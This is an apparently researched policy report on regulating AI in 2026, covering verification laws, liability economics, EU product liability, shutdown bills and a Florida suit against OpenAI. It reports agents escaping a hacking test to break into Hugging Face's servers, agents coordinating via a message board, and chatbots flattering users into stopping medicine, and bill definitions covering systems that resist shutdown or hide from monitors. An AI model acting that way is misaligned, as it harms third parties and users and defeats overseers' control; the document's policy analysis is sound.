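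On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further bills, both about those who assess AI systems. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also convene working groups to identify standards, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses, but only at market rates, and the fee may not depend on the result. The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will bar unregistered auditors from 2029 and set rules on auditors' independence.

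Early drafts of SB 813 went further than the signed law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft would have let private bodies certify models and required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. A later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators removed both ideas. The signed law does not require developers to undergo audits, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

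California will therefore have approved testers before it has a test that anyone must pass. AP reports that leading proposals in Congress include federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but there was no clear consensus in early December on what a final law would contain.

### Companies that measure themselves against each other

Without a common pass mark, some developers may judge their models' risk partly by comparison with competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they might take rivals' models into account when assessing the risk of their own.

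The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people build weapons, strict safeguards on a second model may protect hardly anyone. OpenAI's framework let the company relax its safeguards in such a case if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision, and Anthropic promised to press the US government to act.

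To use such a provision properly, a company has to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and they keep many of their safeguards confidential. An outside test applied to every model would help companies compare them, though it would not settle how much added risk is acceptable.

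The reasoning is particularly weak for flattery. A terrorist looks for the least guarded model, but ordinary users are exposed to the failures of whichever chatbot they use. Suppose a developer with 100m users lets its rate of harmful flattery rise from 2 to 8 in every 10,000 conversations because a rival's rate is 8. If each user has one conversation, the number who encounter harmful flattery rises from 20,000 to 80,000, and the rival's users are no better off. Williams and colleagues make the same point about bad health advice and chatbots that assist suicide attempts. They think the dangers from models that escape control could compound, since several escaped models might interact.

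They also expect standards to erode even if every assessment is correct. One careless company can pull the others down quickly, or the decline can be gradual. If five companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each accepts a 5% rise in total risk as too small to matter, the risk more than doubles after three rounds. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

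The companies' own policies are probably the best evidence for a common standard, and they have changed since October 2025. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. To prevent further weakening, a common standard would need a fixed pass mark or one based on the best achieved rate, because a pass mark based on the industry average would fall if the industry's performance did.

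### Reporting a flaw to every developer

A standard can only include failures that somebody has noticed, and outsiders notice many of them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by researchers at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions to collect the flaws that outsiders find. Shayne Longpre, one of the researchers, says people now either email the developer, and may never hear what happened, or complain on social media, but neither method ensures that the flaw is fixed.

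The researchers propose a standard report form and legal protection for people who test models in good faith. This protection, which they call a safe harbour, would shield testers from lawsuits and account bans but would not reduce a developer's liability to victims. They also want a Disclosure Coordination Center, a clearing house that would track known flaws and what developers had done about them. Ruth Appel, another of the researchers, says AI flaws are often "transferable", meaning that a flaw in one model may also appear in others built in a similar way or from similar data.

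Suppose a user finds that a chatbot approves of stopping a prescribed medicine once the user says they have already stopped. Under the proposal, the clearing house could send the same conversation to five developers, each of which could check its own model within days. If three models fail, the drafters of the sycophancy standard have a new case to include and some evidence of how common the failure is. The scheme would not force developers to fix the failure, but a public record would make it harder for them to claim later that they had not known about it.

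### Capture and delay

Critics worry that the largest companies will write standards that suit themselves. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought safety was only part of OpenAI's reason for asking California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes more specifically that OpenAI asked for things a well-resourced laboratory already does.

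A standard of that kind could burden smaller competitors with costs that a large company barely notices, although exempting small companies, as Lehane proposes, would largely avoid this. It could also certify the largest companies' existing practices as adequate, which the exemption would not prevent.

Supporters can answer that making a voluntary practice mandatory still matters when companies keep revising their voluntary promises. OpenAI would also have broken the monitoring rule, given the gaps it has admitted in its own monitoring. The industry is not united behind the new laws either. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which lists OpenAI among its members, opposed SB 813 two weeks before OpenAI endorsed it. A reasonable test for regulatory capture is whether any of the companies that helped to write a standard would fail it.

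Independent evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they check. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. This does not show that METR softened its findings, and an outsider could hardly have studied the agents without OpenAI's help. But a public fund or a levy on all developers would be a safer way to pay for such work. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told the panel Keith reported on that lawmakers in his state are considering how to handle the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

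The other common objection is that standards arrive too late. California's agency has until 2028 to set up its scheme, and developers will probably have replaced today's models by then. The Business Software Alliance thinks AI auditing methods are too unsettled for a state to endorse, and prefers international standards. It notes that one joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission has already published more than 20 AI standards. But international committees are usually slow, so this approach might lengthen the delay.

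According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that independent verifiers can keep pace with the technology because the law does not prescribe a single test. SB 813 also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. This division of labour is sensible because the rules on who may test, who pays and what to publish can last for years, while testers replace the test conversations every few months. The definition of a failure needs revising more often than the rules but less often than the conversations, so a legislature should probably leave it to a body that can amend it without a new law.

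Revising a testing standard more often does not help with failures that nobody has imagined. Before July 2026, hardly any drafter would have written a test for whether isolated agents would set up a message board and cooperate in a break-in. With compulsory incident reports, such a test could appear in the next edition, but only after the failure had harmed someone.

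## The case for combining the two

People who want to combine common tests with liability expect the tests to catch some failures before anyone has to sue, and lawsuits to deal with harms the tests miss. Economists worked out most of this argument in the 1980s, with factories, medicines and toxic waste in mind.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Journal of Legal Studies, 1984). He asked whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought that liability suited ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment needed direct rules. It is harder to tell which method suits recurring failures in AI models.

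A developer knows its own model better than any official does, which favours liability. But when several models share a failure, no developer can see how often it occurs in the others' models. Suppose five similar agents each go dangerously beyond their instructions once in 10,000 tasks. A developer that ran 20,000 tasks on its own agent would see about two cases and might dismiss them as flukes. A testing body that ran 20,000 tasks on each of the five would see about ten, which would be harder to dismiss.

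Whether a company can pay for the harm its AI causes depends on the company's size as well as the type of failure. A large developer could compensate many families harmed by a flattering chatbot, whereas the maker of a small companion app might go bankrupt after one judgment. Even a large developer could not pay for the worst harm an escaped agent might cause.

A shared failure also makes it easier for developers to escape lawsuits. If a man asks three chatbots whether to stop taking a medicine and all three encourage him to, his family may be unable to show which answer persuaded him, and each developer can blame the other two.

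Liability is usually cheaper to enforce than regulation. Shavell (2012) explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that an authority has to check whether companies obey a rule even if nothing goes wrong, while a court examines a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. If 1,000 factories have ten accidents a year, there may be 1,000 inspections but only ten court cases. The saving is much smaller in an industry with a handful of leading developers, especially if all their models fail in the same way.

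A common testing standard is more attractive for a failure that many models share than for one company's mistake. Liability is still useful because each developer knows things about its own model that a common test will not reveal.

### Why the standard can be low

Shavell modelled the comparison mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on precautions, which lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm h. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h.

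A company that faces only liability chooses its safety spending, x, to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, q the probability that victims sue, h the size of the harm and y the company's assets. It therefore spends too little whenever some victims do not sue or the harm exceeds its assets. Regulators do not know each company's h, so they set one standard for everyone, at the level that would suit a company posing the average risk. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

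Suppose that two chatbot developers can each reduce the chance of a serious failure to 1/(1 + x) by spending $x million on precautions. A failure would do $49m of harm at the smaller developer and $289m at the larger one, and both have enough money to pay for the harm. The ideal spending is $6m for the smaller developer and $16m for the larger. A regulator who knew only the average harm, $169m, would require $12m from both. The table shows the sum of precaution spending and expected harm across the two developers.

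| Rule | Total cost if victims sue 64% of the time | Total cost if victims sue 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $47.2m | $58.0m |
| $12m standard alone | $50.0m | $50.0m |
| $6m standard plus liability | $46.9m | $54.5m |
| Ideal spending by both | $46.0m | $46.0m |

If victims sue 64% of the time, the threat of lawsuits makes the smaller developer spend $4.6m and the larger one $12.6m. Adding a $6m standard raises the smaller developer's spending to its ideal level, while the larger one still spends more than the standard requires because it fears being sued. Combining the standard with liability costs the least of the three rules, but only slightly less than liability alone. If victims sue only 25% of the time, the threat is too weak to make up for a low standard, and a $12m standard is best whether or not victims can sue.

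Shavell proves more generally that combining a standard with liability works better than using either alone, unless the threat of lawsuits is very weak or works perfectly. When the two are combined, the standard should be lower than it would be without lawsuits.

His model also shows that a uniform standard does the least damage when companies pose similar risks. AI models that share a failure can still pose very different risks. Two may flatter users at the same rate, but if one mainly helps programmers and the other is a companion app used by lonely teenagers, a flattery standard would probably need a stricter limit for the companion app.

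In an extension of the model, only the regulator understands the part of the danger that is common to every company. Companies that underestimate this part will take too little care, and a higher standard can correct the mistake. A recurring failure could be such a danger once a public tester had measured it in every AI model. But public testers still rely largely on developers for access, so they may not yet know more than the developers do.

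### When nobody knows what a court will expect

In Shavell's basic model, companies take too little care because they sometimes avoid paying for harm they cause. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) argues for combining the two methods even if every victim sues and every company can pay, because a company does not know in advance how much care a court will call reasonable.

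An earlier version of the paper, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), sets out the reasoning. Suppose a developer whose model does $20m of expected harm could spend another $1m on precautions to reduce that harm by $1m. Beyond this point, more spending would cost society more than it saved. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find its care inadequate, so the precautions would save it $0.5m in expected liability, half of the avoided harm. They would also make that finding slightly less likely. If the chance fell by one percentage point, the developer would save another 1% of $20m, or $0.2m. The total saving is only $0.7m, so the developer will stop short of the ideal level of precautions.

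If a regulation sets a minimum that rules out the most lenient 30% of the standards the developer thought a court might apply, the developer's chance of losing rises from 50% to about 71%, and each percentage point of the old chance becomes worth about 1.4 points. The extra $1m now saves about $0.71m plus $0.29m, which equals its cost, so the developer has enough reason to spend it. The minimum achieves this even though it requires less care than the ideal. Kolstad and his colleagues therefore agree with Shavell that a regulatory standard should be lower when lawsuits support it.

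Kolstad and his colleagues also show that a standard can do harm when the law is fairly clear. A little more spending can then sharply reduce the chance of losing in court, so companies may already spend too much, and a standard would push spending still higher. In the example, if the $1m cut that chance by five percentage points, it would save the developer $1.5m. The researchers cite genetic engineering as a technology with an uncertain legal standard, and car accidents as a well-understood danger. AI agents are probably closer to genetic engineering for now, because courts have hardly begun to decide what a careful developer does.

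Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that the paper's argument needed a further, mild assumption. A more practical weakness is that the argument assumes a low minimum standard only removes the most lenient outcomes. Jurors might instead treat the minimum as the definition of reasonable care. The developer would then expect courts to be more lenient and might spend less on safety than it would without the minimum.

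The case for a combination is stronger when money cannot make up for the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* models accidents that kill or seriously injure people, whom no payment can fully compensate. Negligence law alone works badly for such accidents, and the best policy may include a safety standard as well. The suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI are harms of this kind.

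### How a test result can enter a lawsuit

Suppose a law adopts the sycophancy test with a 5% limit. A man stops taking his heart medicine after a chatbot agrees that he no longer needs it, and he dies. His family sues the developer.

If the model had passed the test with a failure rate of 3%, the developer could use the result as evidence of reasonable care. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as the minimum, so the jury could consider the result and still find the developer careless. The family might show that the test included no conversations as long as his, or that users had already complained about the chatbot's advice on medicines. California's SB 813 gives audits much the same status.

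If the model had failed at a rate of 9%, the family could use a rule called negligence per se. In most American states, a company that breaks a safety law without a good excuse is negligent for that reason alone, if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The family would not need experts to explain what a careful developer does.

The family would still have to prove that the breach caused the death, which is difficult when the limit is a rate. A model that only just met the limit would have given in about five times for every nine times that this one did, so the breach accounts for roughly four failures in nine, or 44%. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not. On these figures alone, the family could win only if the model's rate was more than twice the limit. At 12%, for example, the breach would account for seven failures in twelve.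 The chat log might help the family more if it showed a specific fault that the standard required the developer to fix.

A presumption requires a court to assume something until the other side disproves it. It can favour the developer, as the presumption of reasonable care in the abandoned draft of SB 813 did. It can also favour the victim, by treating a model that failed the test as defective unless the developer shows otherwise. Presumptions matter most when the evidence is thin or when one side holds nearly all of it, as a developer usually does.

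A safe harbour gives the strongest protection to a company that passes. Under a full safe harbour, the family of the man who used the 3% model would receive nothing, even though the model failed him. Legislators can also write narrower versions that bar only punitive damages, cap the compensation, or block negligence claims while leaving strict liability in place.

### The European presumption of defect

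The European Union has chosen a presumption in favour of victims. Its new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers and covers software, including AI. The 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products marketed on or after that date, and products already on sale stay under the old law. The original text covered only products marketed after 9 December, but *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, notes that an official correction added the 9th itself.

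Under Article 10, victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered, if the manufacturer refused to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes the causal link, which would help with the calculation for the 9% model.

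Article 10 also helps victims who face "excessive difficulties" because the product is technically or scientifically complex. If the victim shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, a court can presume them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Passing a test does not give the same certainty. Courts must consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, but a product that meets them can still be defective. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

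The EU has no numerical limit on flattery, such as 5%, that a model could breach. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a victim could argue that a developer who skipped the evaluation had breached a mandatory safety requirement. The developer would reply that the duty is meant to address risks to society as a whole, not to protect individual users from bad medical advice. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so departing from it would probably not be enough by itself to establish a breach. The EU has therefore given safety standards a clear role in lawsuits but does not yet have a standard for flattery.

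The Directive also compensates individuals only, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another kind of claim.

Many member states were late in putting the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Another twelve, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, had draft laws, and seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken only first steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The delay matters because an EU directive generally does not bind private companies until national law puts it into effect. A family in a late country could ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive, but could not rely directly on Article 10 against a developer.

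The drafts also differ, although the Directive is supposed to leave states little freedom. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, notes that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive", so victims there might need to show only difficulties rather than excessive difficulties. Sweden's draft omits the instruction to take compliance with mandatory safety requirements into account. This omission would weaken the connection between the test and the lawsuit for developers who pass. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether departures such as the missing "excessive" are lawful. The states disagree about whether a manufacturer may plead that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

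The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, objects that the Directive's terms are vague and wants the European Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions. The complaint has some merit, since Kolstad and his colleagues found that uncertainty about the law can make companies spend too little or too much. But the Directive is already affecting the advice companies receive. Reed Smith tells clients to coordinate their product liability work with their safety compliance, because compliance can directly affect whether a court finds a defect.

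### Whether passing should block a claim

Shavell's result is a strong reason against a full safe harbour. A combined system can have a low standard because lawsuits make the more dangerous companies do more than it requires. If passing the test blocked every claim, those companies would have no reason to exceed the standard. In the example of the two chatbot developers, a safe harbour would lead the larger one to cut its spending from $12.6m to $6m. The total cost would rise from $46.9m to $60.3m, which is worse than having no standard.

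Legislators could pair the safe harbour with a stricter standard. But they would then need to get the standard right in advance for every kind of developer, and lawsuits would no longer make up for a mistake. The test would also go out of date quickly for AI models.

Supporters of safe harbours reasonably argue that a developer that knows what the law requires can budget for it, and may be less inclined to remove a useful feature out of fear. Protection would also give companies a reason to volunteer for testing and keep the results, whereas liability can tempt them not to look for problems. Limited protection would be enough to provide these benefits. A developer that passes a current test could be exempt from punitive damages for the failure that the test measures, and lose the exemption if it hid results or ignored reports of the same failure. Passing a test for flattery would not protect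 a developer whose agents broke into another company's servers.

American courts have faced a version of this question with cars. A company that meets a federal standard may argue preemption, meaning that federal law displaces the state law under which the victim is suing. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. She claimed that Honda should have fitted one. Federal rules at the time required airbags or other automatic protection in only some new cars.

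The Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. The Transportation Department had wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually, partly to learn which worked best and to win public acceptance. A state duty to put airbags in every car would have conflicted with that plan. Under the federal statute, meeting a standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the majority held that this did not permit a claim that conflicted with the purpose of a federal rule.

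*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar. Thanh Williamson died in the crash of a 1993 Mazda minivan, where her rear seat had only a lap belt. The federal standard let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. This time the court unanimously let the claim go ahead, because the department had no particular wish for manufacturers to keep the choice. It had not required the better belt mainly because it thought the cost too high for the benefit.

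The difference between these decisions could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a federal standard let developers monitor their agents with human staff, other AI systems, or both. If the agency wanted developers to try different methods because nobody knew which worked, a claim that a developer should have used human staff might fail, as Geier's did. If the agency only thought human monitoring was too expensive to require of everybody, the claim would look more like Williamson's. Drafters could prevent years of litigation by stating whether an option is an experiment they want to protect or a minimum that courts may go beyond.

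### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress has been debating how far a federal AI standard should override state standards. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

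The bill would require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The very largest would also have to employ a licensed independent verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's ninth section would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The section is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and would make the federal standard the maximum in these areas.

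The summary mentions no safe harbour for developers that comply. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules on how people and businesses use AI, and laws protecting minors. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims seem to fall under generally applicable laws. But *Geier* shows that a clause preserving such claims may not save all of them. A developer that had passed its annual federal audit might argue that a lawsuit seeking to require monthly audits conflicted with Congress's choice.

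The bill would have little effect on lawsuits about flattery. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that harms users one at a time falls outside it. States could still regulate such chatbots. The bill is more relevant to the July attack, because developers must report a loss of control to the federal government. A plaintiff might be able to use a failure to report as evidence against the developer.

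Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The White House also called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a December 2025 executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill to displace only state laws less strict than its own rules. The new version would also require more incident reports, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, which is more realistic now that the Democrats have won majorities in both houses in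 the November elections. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again.

The economic argument for a combined system favours a federal standard that states can exceed over one that they cannot. California could then set a stricter pass mark, and a Californian victim could cite a developer's failure to meet it in court. Obernolte's side can fairly object that a developer will usually train one model for the whole country, so it might have to meet the strictest large state's rule everywhere, even though voters in other states had no say in that rule.

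Fifty different tests would also make models harder to compare. Congress could avoid much of this problem by defining each failure and setting the test procedure nationally, while letting states choose stricter pass marks. A developer would then run one test and compare the result with each state's pass mark.

### A standard that starts as a lawsuit

A court can also impose a standard before any legislature has written one. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for this on 28 September in his case against OpenAI. His motion seeks a temporary injunction that would bar the company from developing new models without independent outside safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In it, he uses OpenAI's own warnings as evidence against the company and claims that AI leaders have in effect asked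 the government "to tie them to the mast".

The motion also seeks detailed rules for the product, and a judge who granted them all would be designing part of a chatbot. OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of its dangers each time they logged in, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. It could not let the chatbot speak in the first person, as WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

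The legal test could make such an order fairly easy to obtain. Someone seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that waiting for trial would cause harm that money could not repair. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing Florida's consumer protection law needs to show only that it is substantially likely to win. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had already sent the case back to state court in September. No ruling on the motion had emerged by late October.

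Neither WLRN nor WPTV reports who would approve OpenAI's models, what test the approver would use or what result would count as safe. If the order left these questions open, OpenAI might be able to choose a lenient approver. If the judge answered them, the standard would depend on evidence that two opposing sides had selected. A court could reduce the problem by appointing a neutral expert or, once California's scheme is running, by requiring a state-designated verifier.

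An order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, so customers could move to models with the same failure. OpenAI responded to the motion by saying it had already paused training of its most capable models, and a spokesman said governments had "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards for AI".

Lawsuits have sometimes produced rules for a whole industry, usually through a settlement. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled with 46 states and accepted limits on their advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters. It helped that the states sued all the main companies, which sold much the same product. For a comparable AI settlement, several states would have to sue several developers, and the parties would still have to agree on a test.

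The request to control development may also be too broad for one state's court. OpenAI does much of its research in California and would probably argue that a Florida judge cannot decide which models it may build there. The orders about minors in Florida would be much easier to defend on appeal.

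## The case for direct government control, and the case for self-regulation

Florida's attorney general wants a judge to stop OpenAI from releasing new models until somebody has approved them. Supporters of direct government control would give federal officials a similar power over all the leading developers. They argue that tests and lawsuits are not enough when no developer knows how to remove a failure, because a test only shows that the model still fails and a lawsuit comes after the harm. Supporters of self-regulation think that developers are already correcting the failures and that binding rules would hinder that work.

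### A power to stop a model

Suppose a developer worth $5bn has a new model with a 1% chance of causing a $200bn catastrophe. Waiting six months for better safeguards would halve that chance but cost the developer $300m in profit and its users $400m in lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile for the public because it prevents $1bn of expected harm at a total cost of $700m. But the developer can't pay more than $5bn in damages, so waiting cuts its expected liability by only $25m, and it will probably release the model without waiting. An official with the power to block the release could take the full $1bn into account.

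But the official would need a good estimate of the danger. If waiting cut the chance only to 0.8%, it would reduce expected harm by $400m, and blocking the model would do more harm than good. Nobody can yet estimate such chances that precisely.

Unlike a compulsory standard, a general power to stop models could also cover a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

The US government has already stopped two models without such a law. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June because of export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Rep. Ted Lieu's office's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law". This is a good argument for a dedicated law, because a government that sees an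 emergency will probably use whatever power it has, and companies would be better off with published criteria and a right of appeal.

### The Senate draft

Three Senate negotiators discussed a law of this kind in September: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

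Unlike in negligence law, an official could enforce this duty before anyone was hurt. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, so his version might not have covered an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

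### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is more detailed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if developing it took more than $100m of computing at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year.

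Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. An incident could be a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100m of economic damage would also count.

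After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would reach $2m a day for most violations and $20m a day for defying an emergency order.

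The secretary must find that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. This is an odd limit for a law whose supporters want to act before harm occurs, although a model hiding from a monitor would count as an incident even if it hurt nobody.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office says it would address the breach, but the text makes this doubtful. Every kind of incident it covers has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a structured test of their hacking skills.

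The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company facing such large penalties would surely contest it.

If the $500m revenue threshold applies to each model separately, the law would also miss the newest models, which are usually the most capable. One of the two models in the test was unreleased, so it had no revenue, and a model that went on sale this year has none from the previous calendar year. The department could correct this, since the bill lets it redefine which companies and systems the law covers. But it could not alter the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to change the exclusion for testing.

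Some exclusion is sensible, because developers deliberately test whether models resist shutdown and might test less if every worrying result could lead to a federal order. Congress could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

Even then, the law would probably not have stopped the July attack, which had ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. A shutdown switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the bill does not directly require better monitoring.

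It would also do little about flattery, which is unlikely to meet the threshold for deaths or damage. A developer could not switch off copies of a model that people had downloaded to their own machines.

### Who should hold the power

A government could misuse the power to stop a model, for example against a company it disliked. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls. The ban shows why a company might want a judge involved, though it does not show that the June decision was political.

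Anthropic has since proposed a narrower power. Under its draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and incident reporting.

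The word "imminent" could exclude the failures that most concern supporters of government control. If no developer can stop its agents from occasionally exceeding their instructions, the danger is constant, and it may be hard to show that a disaster is about to happen at any particular time.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop development much earlier. They have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the lawmakers' definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents entered such systems without authorisation in July.

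Direct government control would still require standards and liability. Officials need tests to know when to stop a model, as Klobuchar and Cantwell recognise. The Kill Switch Act would give the department 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, so they could appear three months after its binding rules were due. The bill's penalties would go to the government, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still have to sue for compensation.

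### The case for self-regulation

Developers correct failures without a government order. OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it paused training of its most capable models this autumn. It has also delayed its stock market flotation until it can "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, since few businesses want an agent that might break into somebody else's servers.

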